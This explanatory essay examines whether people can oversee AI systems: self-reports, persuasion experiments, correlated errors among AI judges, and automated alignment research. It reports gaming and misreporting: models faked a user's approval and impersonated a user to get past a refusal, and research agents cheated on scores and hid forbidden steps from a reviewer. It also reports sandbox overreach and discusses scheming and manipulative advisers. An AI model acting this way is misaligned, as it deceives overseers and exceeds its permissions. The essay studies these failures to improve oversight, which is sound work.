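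An experiment could separate the two by giving reviewers help in stages. Engineers would first review a set of code changes as they do at work, with the full record available and faults in half of the changes. They would then see each change again with one short passage highlighted and decide whether that passage was correct. The highlight would mark the fault in faulty changes and a random passage in sound ones, so that being highlighted wouldn't reveal whether a passage was faulty. Finally, they would read an explanation of how that part of the software is supposed to work and decide again.

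Suppose the engineers caught 50% of the faults at first, 80% with the highlight and 90% with the explanation. At least 10% of the faults, those caught only with the explanation, would then have escaped because the engineers did not know enough about the software. The 30% caught only with the highlight would be ambiguous, since a reviewer may overlook a passage because they are rushing or because they don't know a fault is likely there. To find out which, researchers could randomly assign half of the engineers to review only a few changes a day, with a bonus for each fault they found and a penalty for false alarms. If these engineers caught close to 80% before seeing the highlight, that would suggest attention limits them more than knowledge does, while a result still near 50% would suggest the reverse.

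The experiment should use faults that agents made in real work and that somebody later discovered, because faults that people invent for an experiment tend to resemble human mistakes. Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with each generation of models. If training keeps removing the errors that an attentive person would notice, lack of knowledge will become a bigger obstacle to catching errors than inattention, even if inattention is the bigger obstacle now.

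## Can an AI persuade people that it is trustworthy?

Someone who can't tell from an AI system's work whether the system is safe might ask it. Current models answer such questions fluently, cite evidence and respond to follow-ups. If the answers were reliable, oversight would need far less skill. But if they are convincing and unreliable, people may trust a system without good reason, and being good at reading code won't protect them.

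### What "I am safe" tells a listener

Suppose 20% of AI systems are misaligned. When asked, aligned systems say "I am safe" 99% of the time and misaligned ones say it 95% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a system is misaligned after it has said so:

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.99) ≈ 19.3%

The listener began at 20% and has learned almost nothing from the AI's statement. It would be informative only if misaligned systems tended to say something different, and they probably wouldn't. A scheming system would lie, and a misaligned system that isn't scheming may not know that anything is wrong with its aims, so it would sincerely give the same answer.

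The table compares the statement with two other kinds of evidence, again using invented numbers.

| What people observe | How often aligned systems do this | How often misaligned systems do this | Chance of misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system says it is safe | 99% | 95% | 19.3% |
| The system says it is unsafe | 1% | 5% | 55.6% |
| The system passes a test that it can't recognise as a test | 95% | 30% | 7.3% |

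A system's admission that it is misaligned is much stronger evidence than a denial, although only one misaligned system in 20 makes such an admission. Developers could easily destroy this evidence by training systems to stop making embarrassing admissions. If aligned and misaligned systems both ended up admitting misalignment 1% of the time, an admission would leave the chance of misalignment unchanged at 20%.

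Asking the same system a hundred times adds very little, because whatever produced the first answer will probably produce the others. Asking for details is more useful. If the refund agent reports that it skipped the gift-card tests because a server was down, the engineer knows to check the server's log for evidence of an outage.

### Models' comments on their own safety

Before releasing a model, Anthropic interviews it about its circumstances. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 was "unusually skeptical of its own self-reports" and repeatedly asked the company to check them against evidence of its internal states. Three months later, the company reported that the concern Mythos 5.1 raised most often was also about its self-reports. The model often noted that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Its ratings of how it felt were highly consistent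 across interviews, but training could make its answers consistent whether or not they were true.

An AI that expresses doubts about its own safety sounds more candid than one that says "I am safe", but a request for verification is evidence of alignment only if misaligned systems make it less often than aligned ones. The verification itself is more valuable because it doesn't have to rely on the model's word. For example, Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5's internal workings indicated that when the model took reckless or destructive actions for a user, it was aware that they were out of bounds.

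Anthropic has also asked its models to comment on its safety assessments. Before publishing the assessment of Mythos 5.1, it had the older Mythos 5 review a near-final draft. Mythos 5 could read many of the company's internal Slack channels, including most of the staff's discussion of the assessment, and could send other AI agents to look into specific points. Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented those discussions or left out important concerns.

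Mythos 5 called the draft "accurate and unusually candid" but had reservations about its omissions. The draft described an incident in which Claude Fable 5.1, the general-release version of the same model, read files outside its sandbox (the closed test environment). Staff had grouped this incident with two similar observations, which the draft covered only in aggregate. The draft's list of blind spots also omitted the limited testing of some rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic published the review and replied that it needed other organisations' permission to describe the two observations, and that no feasible number of tests could characterise behaviours that rare.

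Mythos 5 was judging whether a document matched a record, a much easier question than whether Mythos 5.1 is aligned. Anthropic gives the review modest weight, calling it "an experimental source of additional assurance". The list of omissions is probably worth more than the praise, because it was specific enough that Anthropic had to answer it. The praise came from a model closely related to the one being assessed. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier assessment, raises a similar worry that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions.

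Observed behaviour influenced Anthropic's conclusions more. In the same document, the company raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's own tests had missed those incidents, which outside evaluators caught.

Models also sometimes make false statements to get past a check. In one case that Anthropic's monitoring caught, Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval for a deletion and supplied a quotation the user had never written. In another case, a second AI agent refused to post a code review because a message from another agent did not count as the user's consent. Fable 5.1 then started a new agent and told it "I am [user's name]." A separate safeguard blocked the command.

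Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue an aim of its own. But an agent's account of what its user approved is a weak check for a company to rely on. A model may also say things it knows to be false because its instructions ask it to. Mythos 5.1 was more willing to do this than other recent Claude models when it judged the falsehood to be fairly harmless. A business might therefore get a chatbot to reassure customers even when the chatbot has no grounds for doing so.

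### Models against paid human persuaders

A statement can be poor evidence and still convince people. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who earned money for being persuasive. The researchers recruited 888 people to take a ten-question quiz and rewarded correct answers. Each question had two possible answers and was about trivia, an illusion or a forecast. Some people took the quiz alone, and the rest chatted with a persuader who might be human or AI. The persuader argued for the right answer on a random half of the questions and for the wrong answer on the rest. The quiz takers knew that the advice "may or may not be helpful".

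| What the persuader argued for | Followed Claude | Followed a paid human | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 |
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 |

These figures include people who would have chosen the same answer on their own, so they overstate how often either persuader changed someone's mind. The comparison between Claude and the human persuaders is more reliable, because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other.

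Claude's lead over human persuaders was about three times as large when it argued for wrong answers as when it argued for right ones. Human persuaders had already got 85% of people to the right answer, which left Claude little room to do better. Claude closed about 23% of the remaining gap when it argued for right answers and about 16% when it argued for wrong ones, so its larger lead on wrong answers doesn't mean that it had a special talent for deception.

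Whether a more persuasive adviser helps people depends on how often it is honest. When the advice was honest half the time, people got about 71% of the questions right with Claude and 75% with a human. If people kept following honest and misleading advice at the same rates regardless of how common each was, Claude would become the better adviser once it was honest on more than about 75% of the questions. In practice, people would probably follow an adviser more readily if it misled them less often, which would make its remaining false claims more dangerous.

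Claude's influence faded over repeated exchanges, while the human persuaders' influence did not. Liu and colleagues link the decline to people discovering that Claude was unreliable. Their analysis of the conversations suggests that Claude was more persuasive partly because it expressed more conviction. They repeated the experiment with DeepSeek v3 and found that persuasiveness also depends on the model.

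Claude 3.5 Sonnet is very old by the standards of 2026, and the evidence on newer models is harder to interpret. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safeguards could run an online influence campaign. The model's score fell in the range that the company associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for such a capable model and its targets were simulated people. A model that can influence simulated people might have much less effect on real ones.

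### Willingness to persuade, and persuasion about AI

A model may be able to persuade people of something harmful and still refuse to try. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures willingness, using the Attempt to Persuade Eval. The researchers instruct a model to convince a user of one of 600 statements. A second model plays the user, who initially rates the statement's truth at no more than 20 on a scale of 0 to 100. A third model judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade. Because no real person is at risk, the researchers could include topics such as recruitment to terrorism.

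Many leading models often tried to persuade users when prompted to, even on clearly harmful topics. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that a user should consider joining ISIS. Jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a model's safety training, could make models attempt persuasion even more often.

One hundred of the statements concern undermining human control of AI, the category closest to the danger of an AI talking its overseers out of checking it. Kowal and colleagues caution that a model that argues against safety controls on request is showing a weakness in its safety training. A misaligned model might instead refuse every such request while quietly building a user's trust over months, and this evaluation would not detect it.

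In a small exploratory adaptation of the same test, GPT-4o gave its opinion on 20 decisions about AI safety research without any instruction to persuade. In some cases, such as a decision about withholding a model's capability scores, it argued for the less safe option. It did this less often when the prompt suggested real use than when it mentioned a benchmark or a study, whereas a model hiding its behaviour from testers would be expected to do the opposite. The result is very weak evidence either way, because GPT-4o also played the user and the judge, each version was run only once, and a model can favour a risky choice through bad judgement alone.

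None of these experiments measured whether talking with an AI changes how much people trust AI or how much oversight they want, and there is very little direct evidence on either. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, people were more confident in their answers when they had a chatbot that was wrong half the time. But being confident in an answer is different from being willing to let an AI system work unchecked. Someone could accept a chatbot's arithmetic and still vote for strict regulation of the company that made it.

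### Why familiar signs of honesty fail

A listener has no way of knowing whether Claude argued as confidently for wrong answers as for right ones. People have more evidence when they judge one another's honesty. Many liars hesitate, look nervous or contradict themselves, and these signs are useful because most people find them hard to suppress. An AI system's steady voice and friendly face on a video call are designed, so they would probably be the same whether or not it was telling the truth.

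Training makes an AI's manner even less useful as a sign of honesty, because sounding frank is a good way to win approval. As a model gets better at imitating an honest person, people can learn less from its manner about whether it is honest.

People also draw conclusions about each other that may not hold for AI. A job candidate who can explain a difficult point of contract law can probably be trusted to notice a missing signature, because human abilities tend to be correlated. A model may explain the law well and still miss the signature. Image-recognition systems can mistake one object for another after changes too slight for a person to see, which suggests that they sometimes rely on features people don't notice. If a model's concept of "harm" differed from ours in a similar way, it could discuss harm sensibly in every conversation and still apply the concept strangely in a situation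 nobody had tested.

People may be worse at reading each other than this argument implies. Skilled liars fool people regularly, and much of the trust between strangers depends on contracts, reputations and the threat of punishment. Researchers can also test an AI in ways that nobody could test a human. They can put the same model through one situation a thousand times, change a single detail, or examine the computations that produced an answer. This evidence is far better than a reassuring manner, but collecting it requires specialists, and most users have only the AI's manner to judge by.

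Models may also get better at managing what the specialists see. Among the models Anthropic has tested, Mythos 5.1 is one of the most capable at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### A useful adviser with a hidden aim

In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, Rushing (2026) pictures a persuasive AI as an adviser so useful that people would lose out by ignoring it. Rushing argues that people wrongly imagine a salesman, whom they can recognise and resist.

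In Rushing's example, an AI wants a politician to believe that a long-serving adviser is disloyal. The politician once ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Over a month, the chief of staff mentions that the adviser has often been absent, a think-tank report finds the adviser's past suggestions misguided, and constituents write to demand action on an issue the adviser said to ignore. The AI has influenced or invented much of this evidence. When the politician asks it for arguments against the accusation, it gives the weakest ones it can find.

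The accusation is one of many surprising claims the AI has made, and most of the others were true, so the politician has no particular reason to investigate this one. Rushing doesn't expect AI to convince people that 1 + 1 = 3, and doubts that a misaligned system would need to.

The same reasoning applies to trust in the AI itself. A system like this would never have to argue that it was trustworthy, because people would infer it from months of good advice. But good advice is mainly evidence of ability. The politician's experience with the infrastructure bill, for example, shows only that the AI knew about infrastructure. An aligned system would give good advice, and so would a scheming one waiting for a more valuable opportunity, so people can't learn much from the advice about which kind of system they have.

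Rushing's case is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that AI systems outperform people at every job that can be done remotely, try hard to spread particular falsehoods, cooperate with one another, and can't easily be corrected by training. Current models may fall well short of this, and the experiments give some grounds for optimism. Most quiz takers avoided the wrong answers that Claude argued for. People followed true advice far more often than false advice, though partly because they already knew some of the answers. Facts can also correct existing beliefs. Liu and colleagues cite research in which conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in a wide range of conspiracy theories.

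This resistance may be weaker against Rushing's adviser. Claude argued for the wrong answer on half of the questions, so people had plenty of chances to become suspicious. If an adviser makes one false claim in 500, a careful user who checks 20 claims at random has only about a 4% chance of finding a false one, and might end up trusting the adviser more. On the other hand, the quiz takers worked alone and were not allowed to search the web, whereas a politician has staff, opponents and journalists, some of whom would gain from exposing a lie.

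Rushing replies that an AI that selects and summarises a politician's reading could hide the corrections, and that people often hold on to false beliefs even when they hear the truth. Tobacco executives, for instance, insisted for years that smoking was safe. The example supports both sides, because the public eventually learned the truth from researchers the industry did not control. Much would depend on whether people still had sources the AI had not shaped, and whether the correction arrived before the politician dismissed the adviser.

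A rival AI could provide the correction much faster. But it would have to be able to see the lie and willing to expose it, which Rushing thinks people can't take for granted. Even then, the politician might stop trusting any AI, pick a favourite, or attribute the disagreement to the mistakes AIs sometimes make. A busy official may never ask the two systems to debate the point, and those who take time to check may fall behind colleagues who don't.

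This argument depends heavily on the assumption that AI systems cooperate with each other. If five systems each had an independent 30% chance of exposing a lie, at least one would do so about 83% of the time. If all five were copies of the system that told the lie, the chance might be close to zero. Rushing therefore suggests placing AI systems with conflicting goals where they can catch each other's lies, and avoiding large shared memories that would let copies across a government coordinate. Both measures are far easier to adopt before officials rely on a single system than afterwards.

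### Testing persuasion with a faulty system

An experiment on this question would need to measure whether people can still tell a good system from a bad one after the system has argued that it is trustworthy. Measuring average trust alone would not be enough, because a rise in trust is an improvement if the system is sound.

Researchers could build two versions of a purchasing assistant, one sound and one that secretly favours a particular supplier when prices are close. Each volunteer would use one version for a month without knowing which. Half of each group would then discuss the assistant's reliability with it, and it would argue that it needed no further checks. The other half would discuss something unrelated with it. Finally, all the volunteers would decide whether to spend part of their payment on an independent audit, knowing that they would lose more if they left a faulty assistant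 unaudited.

The table shows some possible results.

| Result | Share who audit the sound assistant | Share who audit the faulty assistant | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an unrelated conversation | 40% | 60% | 20 |
| The assistant's case helps people judge | 20% | 60% | 40 |
| The assistant's case only reassures them | 20% | 40% | 20 |
| The faulty assistant talks people round | 40% | 40% | 0 |

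With about 800 people in each of the four groups, the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point change in the gap. The faulty assistant would have to mislead people only rarely, because frequent errors would reveal that it was faulty, as they did in the quiz. Researchers could repeat the experiment with people whose job is to approve AI systems, who may be much easier or harder to reassure than ordinary volunteers.

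Two more groups could hear a rival system's rebuttal before deciding whether to audit. If they audited the faulty assistant more often than the other groups did, but the sound one no more often, the rebuttal would have helped people tell the two apart. If they audited both more often, it would only have made people more suspicious of AI in general, which would lead a company to run unnecessary audits.

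## Can AI systems assess AI safety research without circular trust?

An AI system's claim that it is safe is weak evidence, so developers rely instead on research, such as tests of the system's behavior and studies of its internal workings. AI systems now do part of that research. Trust becomes circular when people conclude that AI is safe based on an AI system's research, and their reason for trusting that research is more research by AI systems.

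Suppose a developer asks model A to test model B, and A reports no problems. The developer trusts A because it once passed similar tests, which an older model designed and scored. If the older model's tests missed some form of deception, A may miss it in B too, so A's report would not be evidence that B is free of it.

People can rely on an AI's research without circular trust when some check on it would give a different result if the AI were wrong, and when they can trust that check without first trusting AI. Similarly, a nurse can trust a thermometer that somebody has tested in melting ice, because ice melts at 0°C whatever the thermometer reads. Comparing two thermometers from the same faulty batch wouldn't help, because they would agree and both be wrong. The check can itself be a machine, like the proof assistants mathematicians use, but nobody has an equally good check for the claim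 that a model isn't scheming.

### A chain of model generations

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which developers decide whether to trust each new model using research done with the previous one, over many generations. People work with one model, Agent N, on research into aligning the next, Agent N+1. They combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. People do a smaller share of the work each time. The first model, Agent 0, must not be scheming, and people need a reason to believe this that doesn't depend on an earlier model's help.

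The estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring. If assessors give many models a 1% chance of scheming, about one in a hundred of those models should be scheming. Current assessments are less precise. In one risk report, Anthropic described the overall risk as "Very low, but higher than for previous models."

The plan could fail because Agent 0 sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next model. In the second case, people would at least know they had failed and could hold the model back. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with a less obvious failure, in which no agent is scheming and the research convinces careful reviewers, but its conclusion is wrong.

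Researchers can check whether training made a model more capable by running it on a benchmark, but they can't safely check whether it would betray people by giving it the chance. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or small models deliberately made misaligned, and then make a hard-to-supervise judgment about how well the results apply to the real model.

Even jobs that look mechanical involve judgements like this. An agent that probes a model for bad behaviour has to decide what to look for, which situations to build and how to read an ambiguous transcript. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make the most important decisions at first. Later, they expect agents to invent new measures of safety and write the assessments, while people act more like a funding body that reads the reports. A flaw in one of these measures would then affect every study that used it.

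Human researchers also make bad judgements. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and Einstein's special relativity led them to abandon it. The mistake did little lasting harm because later work corrected it, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned model before anyone found the error.

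Bowkis and colleagues think errors in AI research will be harder to find than errors in human research, partly because training on approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, and agents make mistakes that no person would. Copies of one model also share weights and training data, so they may all make the same mistakes. Agents can produce far more research than people can read, with more hidden connections between the results. And the case for a very capable system's safety may rest on concepts that people can't follow. These reasons are plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how many errors reviewers miss in each kind of research.

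### Combining results that share an assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is sound. Suppose people start with a 20% chance that a model is scheming, which is odds of 1 to 4. They then see ten reassuring results. Each was certain to appear if the model is safe and had a 50% chance of appearing if it is scheming, so each result halves the odds. If the ten are independent, the odds become

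(0.20 / 0.80) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.00024

and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.024%.

Now suppose that all ten studies assume the model can't tell when researchers are testing it, and that this has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming model would behave well every time, and all ten results would appear whether or not the model is safe. The chance that a scheming model produces all ten is then

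0.9 × (1 / 2¹⁰) + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

and the chance that the model is scheming, given the results, is

(0.20 × 0.101) / (0.20 × 0.101 + 0.80) ≈ 2.5%

This is a hundred times higher than the first answer, even though none of the studies contains a mistake. It would be wrong to multiply their results as if they were independent.

| Evidence | Chance of scheming |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Ten independent results | 0.024% |
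| Ten results that share the assumption | 2.5% |
| A hundred results that share it | 2.4% |
| Ten that share it, and one that doesn't need it | 1.2% |
| Ten that share it, after researchers cut its chance of being false to 1% | 0.27% |

One study that uses a different method halves the risk, which ninety more studies of the same kind would barely reduce. An AI workforce that can produce a hundred studies overnight is therefore less useful than it seems, unless someone directs it to gather different kinds of evidence or to examine the assumption itself.

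In this example, people know about the shared assumption and have a number for it. In a real body of research, some studies might share a technique and others a dataset, and nobody might have noticed an assumption that all of them rest on. Bowkis and colleagues add that the connections between studies can change suddenly. For example, if a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every earlier study that ruled this out fails at once. A developer could simplify the calculation by asking an agent to pick the few most important studies, but people would then have to trust the agent's choice.

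Scalable oversight doesn't yet solve this. In debate, a judge can narrow a disagreement to one step, which works well if the whole argument depends on that step. A safety assessment consists of many uncertain judgements that depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods have no good way to combine them. They suggest borrowing from forecasting and from safety engineering, where some assessors explicitly map how pieces of evidence depend on one another.

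### How often models make the same mistakes

Experiments show that AI models do share errors, although mostly on tasks much simpler than safety research. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, r, into a number of independent votes:

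effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Kohli estimates that human panels are roughly twice as independent as AI panels, which is consistent with the suspicion that AI research will be more correlated than human research. But the comparison favours people, because the right answer was defined as the one most people had chosen, so an error that most people shared would have counted as correct.

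Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Using different companies' models did little to help, since the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those of several Google models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that harder questions explained little of this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend,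 although in that study models from the same developer did make more similar errors.

Good models are still better judges than bad ones, despite the overlap in their errors. In Hossain and colleagues' test, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 70.5% for five small open models whose errors were much less correlated. But the overlap means that a second and third opinion add less confidence than people might expect.

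Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why choosing a different kind of model may not help. If two checkers wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both accept it with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two checkers each accept 10% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept about 4.2% of false claims. If it is 0.26, both accept about 3.3%. But if the less similar checker is also less accurate and accepts 15%, the share that both accept rises back to 4.3%. Gorbett and colleagues saw something similar in tests on 15 open models. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading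 the models' internal activity, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

### Starting with research that experiments can check

A year before Bowkis and colleagues published their analysis, Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* proposed getting around the problem by automating safety research in the right order. Some safety research tries to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on coding tasks. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, where researchers may disagree about what a result means but can test each interpretation with another experiment. Carlsmith worries most about conceptual research, such as choosing a strategy or deciding which dangers matter, because people can check it only by thinking and arguing about it.

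Humans have a good record of evaluating experimental science, so Carlsmith would automate experimental safety research first. AI systems could then run a huge number of experiments on how to check conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and ask physicists from other fields to reproduce them with the AI's help. Specialists already know the results, so they could tell which methods of checking led the physicists to the right answers.

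Researchers could also study the AI instead of its output. They might train it on problems of difficulty 1, see how it behaves on difficulty 2, and use the pattern to predict its behaviour on difficulty 3, which nobody can check directly.

Carlsmith says it isn't circular to need an AI's help to build an AI that people can trust with conceptual research, because people could build an AI that does physics without first doing much physics themselves. The comparison is fair but limited. Physicists can eventually test what the physics AI tells them, while Carlsmith accepts that the case for trusting a conceptual researcher would itself be partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine the evidence into one judgement. A scheming system could also behave well at difficulties 1 and 2 because people can check its work there, so Carlsmith treats detecting or preventing scheming as a separate requirement.

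### Anthropic's automated researchers

In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) tested the easier part of this plan. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known faults in small models, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. The score combined three to five tests and was zero if the model failed to improve on any of them.

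Chen and colleagues kept one additional test secret for each fault, and the operating system blocked the agents from reading it. The leading methods improved on the untrained model in all ten secret tests, and selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This kind of check avoids circular trust because an agent can't pass it by writing a persuasive report.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea and between them covered seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents with a human idea didn't improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150 an hour.

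Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers had to submit their ideas without trying them out. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it was luck. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find.

Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. If luck typically moves a score up or down by two points, the best of 20 identical submissions will be nearly four points too high on average. In ten cases, agents built training data to imitate a test, and one planned to defend such data as "a generic pressure pattern". In eight, agents tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer who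 had to approve their code. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three for its fault.

The reviewer and the model that confirmed each suspected case of cheating were also Claude Opus 4.8. The 2.4% is therefore the cheating that copies of a model found in other copies' work, and the true figure could be higher. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

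Anthropic's post about the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The paper itself claims only that evaluations chosen beforehand replace open-ended human judgement. Humans still chose the benchmarks, and AI models graded some of the answers.

In a smaller test, which came closer to the chain that Bowkis and colleagues describe, Claude Sonnet 5 helped to align a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet spent about 60 hours creating and testing training data. The best result scored 65% for alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training. The scores came from Petri, an auditing tool in which AI models play out difficult situations with the model under test and judge how it behaves. Because AI did both the training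 and the scoring, this test is much weaker evidence than the secret tests.

### Why good test scores still need a human argument

*Automation collapse* (Irving, Korbak and Hilton, 2024) considers a case in which an AI invents a training method that people don't understand, and people check it only by testing the models it produces. Their confidence then rests entirely on the tests, so they need a good argument that an unsafe model would fail. They would have needed the same argument if they had designed the whole scheme themselves. In this sense, the automated plan "collapses" into a human-written one, even though it seems to hand the hard part to the AI.

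The collapsed plan may still be much faster. Irving, Korbak and Hilton object to the idea that automation lets people skip the argument, not to the speed. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, for example, the secret test shows that a method reduced deception on that test, but somebody still has to explain why a model that passes would also be honest in a situation nobody has tested.

People can avoid the collapse by reading the AI's reasoning and checking it directly, including any new kinds of experiment it proposes. They then depend on their ability to judge unfamiliar arguments, which Bowkis and colleagues expect to fail.

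Irving, Korbak and Hilton suggest first asking whether less automation would be enough. For example, a developer might plan to have an AI design a whole testing programme because they believe it can find situations in which an unsafe model misbehaves. In that case, the developer may need only a model that searches for such situations within a procedure that people have written. People could analyse this procedure more easily, and a weaker model, which is less likely to be misaligned, might be able to run it.

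### Safety tests that AI already runs

Developers are already using AI for safety work, although these questions remain unsettled. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026), by late 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were using models to interpret other models' inner workings, monitor their written reasoning and spot attempted misuse. Anthropic had also built agents that design tests and investigate new models. The researchers Transformer interviewed knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is fit to do safety research by itself, and no agreement on how good it would have to be.

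Sometimes a model works on its own tests. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* points out that Anthropic, short of time, used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software for evaluating Opus 4.6. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence its own evaluation, though this does not show that Opus 4.6 did so.

Models might also judge work by similar models too leniently, but this seems to be a small problem. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which models rated transcripts with and without being told that Claude had written them. Being told this raised the ratings given by Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Even an impartial model can miss flaws if it shares blind spots with the model whose work it is judging.

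An AI-run check can fall short without any favouritism or scheming, as a search by Anthropic in 2026 shows. To find out whether Claude had ever broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, the company had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. Anthropic reported three incidents on July 30, but the search had missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, and identified a fourth incident. Preparing records for an outside organisation was enough to expose the gap.

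### Teams of agents that check less

An automated research programme would use many copies of a model and might naturally have them review one another's work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that this can make checking worse. They asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the models had to decide how much safety to give up.

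Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team built it than when a single agent did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. On another task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A developer who tested Mythos Preview only as a single agent, or as a team only on the news task, would not have seen the large drop in sepsis detection.

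The main cause on the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team kept to their own part of the job. They ran the finished program on real data less often, noticed harm to patients less often and were less likely to fix it when they did. Together these habits statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but much less on the news task. Another Claude model identified the habits from the transcripts, and the study covered only Claude models.

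Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write the safety requirements beforehand. A laboratory could easily do the same with a team of AI safety researchers. This would make the team about as careful as a single agent, but would not correct a mistake that every copy makes.

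### What could break the circle

One way to avoid circular trust is to test AI systems on problems whose answers people know without relying on the AI. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team hides errors in a collection of research papers and another tries to find them with AI help. They also suggest giving agents problems that researchers solved after the agents' training data ended. If an AI reviewer finds 45 of 50 hidden errors, people have evidence for relying on it to find errors of that kind. It may do much worse on errors that nobody thought to plant, so the collection should also include real mistakes that took researchers a long time to discover.

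Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify which AI judges tend to fail together. A developer could then give less weight to agreement between judges that share blind spots, and look for judges with different ones. In their tests, adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three best models by themselves, so its main use might be to flag cases for a person to examine.

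Contradictory answers can reveal some of the errors two models share, even without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues give both models a claim and its opposite at separate times, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, because one of the claims is false. A safety team could do the same with "this model recognised the test" and "this model did not recognise the test". The method can't detect a shared error if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so models that rarely contradict themselves will pass even if they are wrong.

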